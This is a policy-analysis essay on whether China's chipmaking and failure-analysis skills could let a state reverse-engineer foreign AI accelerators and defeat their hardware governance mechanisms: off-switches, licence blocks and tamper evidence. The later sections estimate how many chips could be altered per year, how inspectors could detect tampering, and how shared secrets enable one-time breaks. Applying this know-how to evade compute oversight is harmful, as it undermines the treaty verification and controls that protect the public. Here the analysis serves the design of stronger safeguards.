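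The measurement at the transistor mattered because the light does not necessarily come from the defect, as Le, McGinnis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Electrical Probing Role in 14nm SOI Microprocessor Failure Analysis*. For example, a broken wire can leave a working transistor further along half switched on, which makes it glow. An analyst who cuts there will find nothing wrong with the transistor and will have destroyed the evidence around it.

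### How small the target is

Kirby and Gu give the precision of each method in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*. Comparing their figures with the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured or estimated for N+3, SMIC's newest process, shows how well each method works on that process.

| Step | Narrows the fault to | On N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test | One cell | About 228 by 114 nm, with six transistors |
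| Optical localization | Hundreds of nanometres | About 5 transistors in a 200 nm square, 28 in a 500 nm square |
| Electron-beam probing | Tens of nanometres | One transistor or a few, with gates 57 nm apart |
| Nanoprobing | A single transistor or wire | Needles must land on contacts tens of nanometres apart |
| TEM slice | A layer a few tens of nanometres thick | Thinner than the distance between two gates |

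A 30 nm slice covers only a quarter of a memory cell's shorter side, or about an eighth of its longer side. Even when the tester has identified the exact cell, an analyst who slices it at random will probably miss the defect. Nanoprobing narrows down where in the cell to slice. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes many of these instruments, used it to find the one faulty transistor of the six in a cell, in a demonstration on a commercially available 7 nm chip.

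Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells nanoprobers, reports that physical analysis without nanoprobing used to succeed more than 90% of the time but now succeeds less than 5% of the time at the most advanced nodes. It says nanoprobing brings the rate back above 90%. Those nodes are finer than SMIC's, so the rate at 7 nm without nanoprobing is presumably higher than 5%. But the need for nanoprobing began well before the newest nodes. *Nanoprobing and EBAC for Improving Failure Analysis Success Rates* (2018) presents three subtle defects on a process finer than 14 nm that analysts might have missed without nanoprobing or a related electron-beam technique. Together with the GlobalFoundries cases, this evidence suggests that a 7 nm-class factory probably could not diagnose its subtler faults with older equipment alone.

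### Faults that multi-patterning adds

SMIC also has to diagnose kinds of fault that a factory with extreme ultraviolet machines can partly avoid, such as those caused by quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its fins by printing lines 128 nm apart and turning each into four. The factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, removes the line, and then repeats the process using the two remaining strips of film as templates.

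Suppose the first template is 48 nm wide and both films are 16 nm thick. The final lines and the gaps between them are then all 16 nm wide. If the template is 2 nm too wide, the gaps become 16, 18, 16 and 14 nm. If the first film is instead 1 nm too thick, they become 17, 16, 17 and 14 nm. Real fins are narrower, but the same principle applies. An analyst who can measure the gaps to within a nanometre can work out which step has drifted. This requires a TEM and knowledge of how the pattern was built up.

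In the metal layers, the gaps usually become the wires. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which fits quadruple patterning. Narrower wires have more resistance, so an uneven layer can make a circuit too slow without breaking anything. Such a fault may appear only at some voltages or clock speeds.

Misalignment is a separate problem. Multi-patterning produces long parallel lines that further exposures have to cut into pieces. With wires about 23 nm wide and 32.5 nm from centre to centre, the space between neighbours is roughly 10 nm. A cut that is off by more than about 5 nm leaves a sliver of one wire or nicks the next, unless the factory uses materials that protect the neighbouring wires.

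SMIC has added to these difficulties to gain density. Unlike TSMC's N6, SMIC's N+3 puts the contact to a transistor's gate directly above the working part of the transistor, where a misplaced contact can cause a short circuit. SMIC's fins are also taller for their width than TSMC's, with a ratio of about 9.5 to 1 compared with 7.8 to 1. Ahmad and Wagner explain that fins become fragile and variable if this ratio is too high.

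SMIC clearly still has more to learn. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judged N+3 unsuitable for large AI chips because its older lithography is limited and the process is new, which would keep yields low. Someone who believes in SMIC's analysis skill can accept this. SMIC took on a harder process than TSMC's N6 with worse machines, and still sells phone processors made with that process. On this view, its engineers have had to diagnose more kinds of fault than TSMC's did at the same density, and will have learned more about how to find them.

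### Debugging Huawei's designs

Huawei has a different problem, because a perfectly manufactured chip can still contain design errors. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) reports that wiring and logic errors still end up in manufactured chips despite extensive automated checks. This can happen repeatedly with the same design. SemiAnalysis counted six revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server processor before it shipped, and 12 versions of its successor, Sapphire Rapids, by mid-2022, when Intel was still revising it. NVIDIA and AMD needed far less time, which SemiAnalysis credits to better simulation and checking before manufacture.

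According to SemiAnalysis, a full set of new masks for a 7 nm chip costs more than $10 million. A revision may need only some of the masks, but making them, processing the wafers and packaging the chips takes a few months. David Akerson of Thermo Fisher told Wong (2022), in *Circuit Editing Evolves to Meet Semiconductor Needs*, that the wait for new samples alone is six to eight weeks.

Circuit edit is useful when engineers have a plausible fix but aren't sure it will work. If each fix has a probability p of working, they will need 1/p attempts on average. When p is one half, a team without circuit edit orders new masks twice on average, while a team that can first try each fix on a finished chip orders them once, saving several months and perhaps millions of dollars. An edit can also bypass a mistake that prevents engineers from testing the rest of the chip. *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining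 Applications in Circuit Edit*, by Tan, Hallstein and colleagues, reports that Intel has relied on circuit edit since 1989 to bypass such mistakes and to test corrections to slow circuits.

The method suits small changes, such as rerouting a few wires or disabling a transistor, but fixing a mistake that requires a large new block of logic still needs masks. Akerson told Wong that editing is more likely to alter how nearby transistors perform in chips with fins, which include all of SMIC's 7 nm-class products. Akerson (2023) also writes in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* that operators need to understand ion beams, the gases used with them and circuit layout, and that even experts sometimes fail.

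Huawei has good reason to want people skilled in circuit editing. Ahmad and Wagner note that US restrictions cut it off from Western chip-design software, so it had to develop its own tools with SMIC and Chinese universities. Newer tools probably let more mistakes through, which would leave more debugging to do on silicon. But most of the Kirin 9030's processor core designs come from the Kirin 9020, and reusing circuits that already work introduces fewer new mistakes. Huawei has not published how many revisions its chips needed, so the case for its circuit-edit skill rests on what other designers of such chips do.

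### Why the skill might carry over

The argument for transfer begins with the instruments, which work the same way on anyone's chip. Instruments that show how a faulty transistor switches, and ion beams that expose broken wires, can also be used on working parts. An ion beam that reroutes a wire to correct a mistake could also reroute one to disable an alarm. Best considers this kind of attack almost impossible to prevent, because the change is effectively one more manufacturing step. The defences Best describes include lookalike gates, which mislead anyone reconstructing the circuit from images but mostly just delay an attacker, and keys derived from the chip's own metal layers, which would be lost if someone altered the metal. Rambus was still researching these keys in 2020.

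Analysts already use these methods on chips whose makers they don't trust. Rahman and Asadizanjani discuss them as a way to find hardware trojans, which are malicious changes that an outside factory might slip into a customer's design. The inspector examines working circuits to find out what they do, rather than why a circuit failed.

Failure analysts also practise daily at working out what produced an image. Ahmad and Wagner's own work on the Kirin 9030 shows how far this can go without the maker's files. Their measurements of the processor cores alone fitted more than one way of patterning the fins, including an unusually complicated one. When they cut into what they took for graphics logic, they found rows of three and five fins, which made no sense until chemical analysis showed that they had hit a neighbouring block of memory. The spacing of the memory's fins helped them settle on the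 simpler scheme, with lines 128 nm apart. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, had spent only about a year and a half building the laboratory. If a new commercial laboratory can work out SMIC's process from a shop-bought phone, the argument goes, SMIC's more practised analysts should be able to do the same with a foreign chip. But Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC built its transistors and wires. They did not try to reconstruct a circuit or find a secret in it, which are different tasks.

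Staff skill may matter more than equipment. Akerson warns newcomers that mastering circuit edit takes time and practice, and a factory with a difficult process supplies a steady stream of failed chips to practise on. Automation weakens this point somewhat. Kirby and Gu describe the preparation of TEM slices as once an artisan's job but now routine, because software handles alignment and calibration. A laboratory therefore now needs less skill to produce good slices, though choosing where to slice and interpreting the result still take judgement.

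The number of such analysts in China is probably growing. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Licensing a process does not guarantee its yield, because the new factory's machines differ slightly from those on which SMIC developed it. Hua Hong will have to find the faults in its own production, and if the argument is right, it will need its own analysts to do so.

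## The view that the production record proves less than it seems

SMIC's yields could have risen without much of the laboratory work that the second premise requires. Its engineers may have brought solutions from TSMC and Samsung, and inspection machines on the production line may have found most of the remaining defects. Huawei may also have accepted poor yields and paid for new masks whenever a design contained a mistake.

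### Engineers from TSMC and Samsung

SMIC has depended on TSMC's people from the start. Its Taiwanese founder, Richard Chang, hired a team of engineers from TSMC, according to Verdict. Nenni (2009) writes in *TSMC versus SMIC* that four months after installing its equipment in August 2001, SMIC was making 18 products on four processes. Four months is only long enough for a few production runs, far too few to develop four processes by diagnosing failures.

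TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, claiming that it had hired away more than 100 TSMC employees. One witness estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of its 180 nm logic process, according to a statement from TSMC. TSMC also produced an email in which a SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows, the step-by-step sequences for making a chip. These were a plaintiff's allegations, but in a later round of the dispute a jury agreed with TSMC on 61 of the 65 violations it alleged, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SMIC, TSMC drop swords; SMIC's Chang out, Huahong NEC's Wang in* (2009).

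Liang Mong Song, who became SMIC's co-CEO in 2017, led the development of its finer processes. He had spent 17 years at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* adds that Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung, but gives no source for the number.

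In December 2020 Liang tried to resign after SMIC appointed a vice chairman without consulting him. Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) reported that online media circulated his letter, and Zafar reproduces a full translation. Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, which would take an average company more than ten. He also wrote that 7 nm development was complete and that trial production would begin in April 2021. He later withdrew the letter and stayed. The schedule held up, though Liang's grievance gave him reason to exaggerate. MinerVa dated production of its mining chip to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*.

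DiskMFR's *Liang Mengsong*, a page on a vendor's website, credits Liang with raising the yield of SMIC's 14 nm process from 3% to over 95% in 298 days. The 95% figure goes back at least to Chinese and Taiwanese press reports, which Shilov repeated in *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019* (2019). But SemiMedia's *SMIC 14nm has entered mass production stage* (2020) reports that SMIC was still describing the yield as "steadily rising" in August 2020, and a yield of 95% has little room to rise. Zafar's *SMIC Rumored To Have Achieved 95% 14nm Chip Yield* explains that Taiwanese engineers also doubted the figure, because the share of SMIC's revenue from 14 and 28 nm chips had dropped from about 15% to 5% in one quarter. Their objection is weaker, since revenue also depends on orders, and US rules had just cut Huawei off.

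Under the simple yield formula, raising yield from 3% to 95% means removing about 70 of every 71 defects, in a period long enough for only about five full production rounds. If the story is true, one or two gross faults must have been ruining almost every chip. Samsung had been mass-producing 14 nm chips since December 2014, and engineers who had already run a 14 nm line could have recognised such faults from experience. In this way, imported experience could replace the failure analysis otherwise needed to diagnose them.

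SMIC was also well placed to reuse foreign solutions at 7 nm. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018 without extreme ultraviolet machines, and SMIC had stockpiled the same models of lithography machines used to make the industry's first 7 nm chips, according to Taipei Times (2023).

### Two ways to copy a process

When TechInsights first examined the MinerVa chip in 2022, it wrote that initial images suggested "a close copy" of TSMC's 7 nm process, a remark that SemiAnalysis quoted. Its fuller study, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, was milder and found "many similarities". Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports that the gates, fins and wires were further apart than in comparable processes. TechInsights also noted that SMIC had moved from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, while a similar step had taken TSMC three years and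 Samsung five.

Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, disputed that SMIC had simply copied TSMC. SMIC's fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10 nm process, and its gate and metal pitches matched that process. SMIC reached 89 million transistors per square millimetre by using short standard cells and separating them in a space-saving way that TSMC adopted only in its second-generation 7 nm process. Jones took the wide gate pitch as a sign that SMIC was still struggling with transistor performance. If SMIC had TSMC's complete recipe and could follow it, it would presumably have used TSMC's 7 nm dimensions.

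SMIC could have learned whatever it did copy from former TSMC employees or by taking TSMC's chips apart. If former employees supplied the knowledge, the resemblance is no evidence of skill in a Chinese laboratory. If engineers in China took the chips apart, the resemblance supports the inference, because those engineers would already have done part of what premise 4 describes.

Liang's earlier career is a precedent for copying a rival's technology by hiring its staff. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) describes a report by outside experts that TSMC submitted in its lawsuit against him. The experts compared four generations of chips under electron microscopes and found that Samsung's came to resemble TSMC's in seven process areas after Liang left TSMC. TSMC considered these features nearly impossible to copy and concluded that Liang had leaked its secrets. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against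 Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

But Liang had left TSMC by 2009, about nine years before its 7 nm process reached mass production. He could have taken general methods and early work on fins to SMIC, but the details of that process would have had to come from people who left later. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* reports that a search of a Chinese careers site in early 2025 found dozens of former TSMC specialists working at Huawei, some in yield engineering. It focuses on staff moving from TSMC's factories in China, the more advanced of which makes 16 nm chips. It therefore shows that experienced people were available, but not that anyone took the 7 nm process to SMIC.

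Copying from chips also has limits. As Abt noted, a teardown doesn't identify the machines used to make a chip. It also doesn't reveal most of their settings, such as how long an etching step ran and at what gas pressure. Engineers can therefore use a teardown to learn what to build, but they still have to work out how to manufacture it.

SMIC also would not have needed its own laboratory to learn the dimensions, because TechInsights sells reconstructions of manufacturing processes to subscribers. Huawei had an even easier source, because TSMC made 7 nm phone processors for it from 2018. Foundries give their customers design rules, which set out the smallest widths and spacings the factory can print, because customers need them to lay out a chip. Huawei would therefore have known much of the geometry without taking a chip apart.

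The two routes can also overlap. SemiWiki says reverse engineering has always been a normal part of the chip business, and TSMC itself took SMIC's chips apart to gather evidence for its first lawsuit. SemiWiki also says that in the TSMC cases, employees with prior knowledge did the reverse engineering. A former TSMC engineer looking at a cross-section would know which of several possible steps had produced a structure. Public evidence doesn't establish how much SMIC learned by each route, so the resemblance is weak evidence that China can analyse foreign AI chips.

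Imported knowledge explains less about SMIC's later work. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's finest wires are closer together than those on TSMC's N6, so SMIC could not have learned how to make them from N6's recipe. A factory also has to adjust even a stolen recipe to its own machines. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* judges that in 2021 SMIC lacked experience and skill in using the equipment it already had. It would have had to gain much of that experience on its own production line.

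Engineers hired from elsewhere are also part of China's engineering workforce once they work in Shanghai. SMIC had 2,335 research and development staff when a core engineer left in 2021, according to Global Times' *SMIC announces resignation of core technical personnel* (2021). SMIC said the departure had no significant effect, as a company would be expected to say. Still, if Liang brought 200 people from Samsung, they were about a tenth of the 2,000 he led.

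Foreign advisers are a bigger problem for premise 3. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC received significant foreign technical advice both before and after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022. After that date, the advice came only from people the US rules didn't cover. Several sources also described South Korean firms training Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run factories. None of them mentioned foreigners doing SMIC's failure analysis, which is separate from maintaining equipment or running a factory.

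### Finding defects on the production line

A factory can find defects before its chips are finished. Between manufacturing steps, inspection machines scan wafers, usually with light, and compare each die with its neighbours. The dies should be identical, so any difference may be a defect, such as a particle, a gap in a wire or residue from etching. An electron microscope then photographs some of the suspicious spots from above without cutting the wafer. Other instruments check that each layer lines up with the one below.

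Test structures catch faults electrically. Factories build them in the narrow strips between dies, which are destroyed when the wafer is cut apart. One type is a pair of interlocking metal combs that should never touch, so any current between them means a short circuit. Another is a long chain of vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring, which conducts only if every via works. Each structure tests one part of the process, so a failure narrows the search for the cause.

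Engineers can then use statistics to trace losses to a machine. Suppose a factory has four machines for the same etching step, and one of them adds 0.4 defects per square centimetre. On a 140 mm² phone processor, wafers from that machine would yield 43% fewer good dies than the rest. Production records would soon show the difference, and engineers could raise the factory's average yield by 12% by taking the machine out of service, without finding out what the defect looked like.

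Even the GlobalFoundries failures that needed a TEM had left a pattern on the wafer, a triangle in one case and a ring in the other. Engineers might have found the responsible step by comparing those patterns with each machine's records. SMIC had the equipment for this kind of work because, according to CSIS, the early US controls left much advanced inspection and measurement equipment unblocked.

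SMIC has not published how much of its improvement came from each method. On TD Cowen's estimates, inspection and statistics would have had to remove 57 to 70% of the original defects to account for the whole rise in phone-chip yields. A reduction that large is believable for a young process, in which particles, misprinted patterns and badly adjusted machines tend to cause most of the losses. It becomes less believable as yields rise and fewer easily fixed faults remain.

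Inspection from above can miss faults beneath the surface, such as a hollow inside a wire or a badly formed gate. It can also miss faults with no visible shape, such as the misplaced dopant in GlobalFoundries' leaking transistors.

Test structures reveal few examples of rare faults. Suppose a processor has a billion vias and its maker is willing to lose 10% of dies to broken ones. Only about one via in 9.5 billion can then be faulty, so a test chain of a million vias would fail about once in 9,500 chains. With 100 such chains on each wafer, engineers would see one failure in every 95 wafers. The failed processors would provide far more examples, but engineers would have to find one broken via among a billion, which requires fault localization and laboratory work.

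An optical instrument on the production line can monitor the spacing of fins on every wafer, but it infers the spacing from reflected light, using a model that engineers normally check against TEM slices. SMIC would therefore need a competent TEM laboratory even if it relied mainly on inspection. But slicing a regular pattern at a place chosen in advance is much easier than finding and slicing one faulty transistor.

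### Shipping at a low yield

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips at yields that TSMC would probably have considered poor. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield at about 50% in 2023, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* cites reports that up to 80% of SMIC's 7 nm chips were faulty. It adds that SMIC and Huawei had nearly unlimited state funding and strong domestic demand for AI chips.

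Huawei could afford low yields on phone processors. CSIS assumes a price of $10,000 per wafer, similar to what Apple paid TSMC at 7 nm, and 550 processors on each wafer. Each working processor would then cost about $36 at a 50% yield and $91 at 20%. Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo research company that CSIS cites, estimated that Apple was paying TSMC $110 for a newer 4 nm processor. SMIC may charge more than $10,000 per wafer, but an expensive phone could still make a profit, and the government could cover any loss. CSIS calculates that buying 35,000 wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year, about a tenth of the state chip fund that China was reportedly preparing in 2023.

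Production capacity is harder to buy than wafers, because export controls limit the supply of machines. One CSIS source put SMIC's total capacity for 14 nm and 7 nm chips in 2023 at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third used for 7 nm. That third would be enough for about 38 million phone processors a year at a 50% yield, but only 15 million at 20%. Huawei reportedly expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with these processors. SMIC and Huawei therefore had a strong reason to raise yields even if money was no concern.

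Profits are a poor guide to what those yields were. López's *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* gives a rule of thumb that production needs a yield of at least 70% to be profitable, but the *Financial Times*' sources said the Ascend line had become profitable at nearly 40%. The threshold depends on the chips' price, and customers who can't easily buy NVIDIA's best chips may pay a high price. SMIC's net profit rose 262% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026), but that figure includes its large business in older chips.

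Designers can also raise the yield without changing the factory, by designing chips to tolerate defects. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes this practice as nearly universal at advanced nodes. NVIDIA, for example, can switch off a damaged part of a chip by blowing tiny fuses on it.

Selling chips with a few faulty cores can greatly increase the yield of a large chip. If every defect is fatal, a 665 mm² accelerator die has a yield of 14% at a defect density (D) of 0.3. If instead 32 identical computing cores cover 60% of the die, and the company sells any die with at least 28 working cores, defects in the cores rarely matter and the yield rises to about 45%. Without spare cores, process engineers would have to reduce D to 0.12 to get the same yield. Testers have to identify the faulty cores, but they do not need to know why those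 cores failed.

The reported doubling of the Ascend 910C's yield could therefore have come partly from accepting more damaged dies, and it could also have come from the TSMC-made dies in many 910Cs. The increase in phone processor yields is harder to dismiss, because a phone processor has fewer identical parts to spare and a willingness to accept low yields doesn't explain why yields rose.

### New masks instead of circuit edits

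Huawei's designers may have had few mistakes to fix. The company had been selling phones with its own 7 nm processors since 2018, when it could still license American design software and have TSMC make the chips. It had also planned a 7 nm AI accelerator for production at TSMC in 2020. Much of the logic in these designs could carry over to SMIC's process, although engineers would have had to lay it out again using SMIC's standard cells.

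Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the Mate 60 Pro's processor with pirated American software. If so, its designers had mature tools for that chip, and the argument that weaker home-made tools forced Huawei to do more debugging on finished silicon applies only to later products.

Designers can catch many of the remaining mistakes before manufacture by simulating the chip in software or running its design on racks of programmable chips. They can also include spare gates, or switches that let software turn off a faulty feature. If a mistake still gets through, they can order new masks. CSIS estimated that about 20 million Huawei phones would use the new processor in 2023. At that volume, a $10 million mask set would cost 50 cents per phone.

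Circuit edit can save both time and money, and the time matters more. But Huawei may not have needed to save time, because it had almost three years between losing TSMC's services in September 2020 and launching the Mate 60 Pro. That was enough for about half a dozen revisions of six months each, provided SMIC's process was ready. Huawei probably did use circuit edit, as other large chip designers do. Examining the phones wouldn't reveal this, because engineers edit prototypes and then build the fix into the masks.

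### Effect on premises 2 and 3

Premise 2 is that SMIC and Huawei needed advanced failure analysis, and premise 3 is that engineers in China did that analysis. The alternative explanations mostly weaken premise 2.

| Explanation | Effect on premise 2 | Effect on premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers hired from TSMC and Samsung | Large for N+1 and early N+2, small for N+3 | Almost none, since they worked in China |
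| Foreign technical advice | Small, since its content is mostly unknown | Some, though no source mentions failure analysis |
| Inspection, test structures and statistics | Large for early yield gains, small for buried or rare faults | None |
| Tolerance of low yield | Large for accelerators, small for phones | None |
| Simulation, reused designs and new masks | Nearly total for circuit edit, none for other analysis | None |

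These explanations are stronger together. On N+2, hired engineers could have avoided many faults from the start, inspection could have found most of the rest, and Huawei could have bought the chips whatever the yield. N+2 provides the best evidence of rising yields, but it is also the process for which SMIC could borrow most from TSMC. N+3 relies less on TSMC's work, but TrendForce put its yield at only about 20% in December 2025, and a company can reach 20% with many faults still undiagnosed. The public record doesn't yet show SMIC bringing a process it developed largely by itself to a high yield.

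N+3 could become that process if Ascend 950 production shows that N+3's yield has risen well above 20%, because imported recipes would explain little of the gain. For now, the production record suggests that SMIC probably did some single-transistor analysis, but a small, competent laboratory could have done enough of it to explain the record.

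## The view that scale matters more than skill

A small, competent laboratory might be enough to take one foreign accelerator apart and learn how it enforces its limits. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, and a focused ion beam works on one chip at a time. Some researchers therefore doubt that states could remove the limits from a whole fleet of chips, even though they accept that states have the necessary skill. If they are right, the number of chips a state could alter in a year matters most, and SMIC's production record gives little information about that.

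### Who would attack the chips

Ansari divides possible attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise what their chips are computing. Existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups in a country that tolerates them could attack some chips physically. States could edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole chip. But Ansari writes that these attacks "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible" even for very capable attackers.

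Ansari therefore accepts that states may be able to open the chips, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors could find this evidence by examining chips, cutting through samples or noticing gaps in a register. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can discover that a country is diverting nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. For firms and private groups, defeating the protection should cost more than obeying the rules.

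Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how large an attack on their proposed device, the flexHEG, could become. The device puts a supervising processor in a sealed enclosure. A company hiding violations from its own government would fear whistleblowers, so it could use only a few trusted employees and alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state secretly violating a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. A state that broke the treaty openly could use thousands, and could set up a process for disabling the protections on one accelerator after another.

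*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that tamper evidence could be enough wherever inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. If a state had openly left a treaty, the chip would have to disable itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, sets the goal of withstanding tampering even by states. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate what defeating each additional device would cost.

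### How many chips an attacker needs

The number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on the goal. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data may require only one, while escaping a licensing scheme could require altering thousands or millions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, proposes off-switches to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. It mainly assumes that the attacker is a secret private project with a $1 billion budget, and treats a state working openly as a more ambitious case.

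A limit of 10,000 chips would still allow serious work. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s in 56 days, while Meta used 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically trained on more than 100,000 H100s, and that the largest data centres then under construction would hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

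### A worked estimate

Petrie and Aarne list what determines whether an attack on hardware can scale: the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. Leaving cost aside for the moment, these give a simple formula:

chips per year = instruments × operating hours per year × success rate / hours per attempt

Suppose a state has 50 suitable instruments running all year, each attempt takes 20 hours, and half the attempts succeed. It could then alter

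50 × 8,760 × 0.5 / 20 = 10,950 chips a year.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and no public source fixes them for current accelerators. The table changes one at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Chips altered per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10,950 |
| Instruments | 50 | 10 | 2,190 |
| Instruments | 50 | 200 | 43,800 |
| Hours per attempt | 20 | 100 | 2,190 |
| Hours per attempt | 20 | 5 | 43,800 |
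| Success rate | 50% | 10% | 2,190 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% | 19,710 |
| Share of the year in operation | 100% | 60% | 6,570 |

With 10 instruments, 100 hours per attempt and a 10% success rate, the total is 88 chips a year. With 200 instruments, five hours per attempt and a 90% success rate, it is about 315,000. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what one would need to know than for predicting what China could do.

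With the original inputs, altering enough chips for a training run like DeepSeek V3's would take about ten weeks. Altering Petrie's 10,000 would take 11 months, and altering a fleet of 300,000 would take 27 years, long after the chips had become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an accelerator generation stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A state that started altering chips when the successor launched would have altered 30,000 to 43,000 in that time.

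Money might not be the main obstacle for a state. Altering 100,000 chips in one year at the same speed and success rate would take 457 instruments, which would total about $1.4 billion if each cost $3 million. If every failed attempt ruined a $30,000 accelerator, the state would also lose $3 billion in chips. The total of $4.4 billion, before wages, is close to the $4.2 billion a year that CSIS calculated for buying 35,000 wafers a month from SMIC.

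The closest published cost figure also suggests that Ansari's "economically implausible" is too strong. bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a hardware engineer's assessment of a small secure computer, estimates that recovering keys costs roughly $10,000 per device once the design has been studied. Reading out a key differs from altering a circuit, and an accelerator is a much more complicated chip. But if the cost were similar, $1 billion would cover 100,000 chips. Enough instruments and trained operators could be harder to find than the money.

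Altered chips also have to work reliably. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions, according to Petrie and Aarne, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If altered chips made hardware faults ten times as common, a run of that size would stop two or three times an hour. A chip that seemed to work in the attacker's laboratory might therefore be useless in a cluster.

### Designs that make each chip slower to alter

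Chip designers can influence two of the inputs, the time per attempt and the success rate. The 10,000 security blocks described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would affect both. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work and stops that part unless the block has recently received a valid licence. An attacker would need to disable most of the blocks without damaging the work they control.

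Suppose that means 5,000 separate edits, each taking ten minutes. One chip would then take 833 hours, and 50 instruments could attempt only about 526 chips a year. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chance that all 5,000 do so is

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%,

and the state would free three or four chips a year. At 99.99% per edit, it would free about 320. Both figures are far below the 10,950 in the first estimate.

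This calculation assumes that the attacker must defeat the blocks one by one. If all the blocks shared a weakness, the attacker might exploit it in all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs, including some that don't rely on random numbers or on cryptography. The blocks have also only been proposed so far, and NVIDIA's current accelerators have far fewer security components.

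### Finding altered chips by inspection

A state that wants to cheat secretly has to worry about inspectors as well as throughput. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors could choose chips at random by their identification numbers and check them for tampering, with video surveillance as a further safeguard. If a fraction f of the chips are altered and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is roughly

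1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 10,950 chips in a fleet of 100,000 have been altered, inspectors who check 50 chips have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Even if they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, the chance would be about 94%. This is good evidence that scale matters, because altering enough chips to be useful also makes discovery very likely.

But if the state had altered only ten chips, a sample of 50 would have a 0.5% chance of including one. Inspectors would have to check about 26,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%. They also can't sample smuggled chips whose location they don't know, and with those chips the state can act much as an overt adversary would.

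The calculation also assumes that tampering leaves a visible trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the check as easy if the chips already have good tamper evidence, but it is far from certain that AI accelerators do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and listed its compatibility with leading AI chips as an unsolved problem. Petrie and Aarne add that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing.

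### When one success is enough

The best reply to this view is that an attacker may not need to alter many chips. The cost of an attack on n chips is roughly

F + n × c,

where F is the cost of the first success and c the cost of repeating it on each further chip. Laboratory skill mainly reduces F. The argument from scale assumes that c remains high, but for some attacks it is close to zero. Wouters, in lecture slides on hardware security, uses the phrase "Break Once Run Everywhere" for such attacks and gives pay-television smartcards and modified game consoles as examples.

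This can happen, for example, when many devices share a secret. MITRE's *FW/SW Update Integrity Shared Secrets Extraction* warns that someone who extracts a shared secret from one device can create a malicious software update that every device using that secret will accept. Its example is a line of Siemens industrial controllers. The security company IOActive (2025) read the contents of a supposedly secure memory in a cheap microcontroller and judged that this added substantial risk for products that share a secret across devices, but little for products with a different secret in each device.

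Designers can avoid many shared secrets. The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has the chip store only a public key, which can check a licence but cannot create one. The issuing authority keeps the private key that creates licences, so the chip holds no secret to extract. Petrie also suggests using different licensing keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft from the authority would not unlock all of them. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that name a particular chip and carry a serial number, which prevents an owner from copying one licence to other chips or using it twice.

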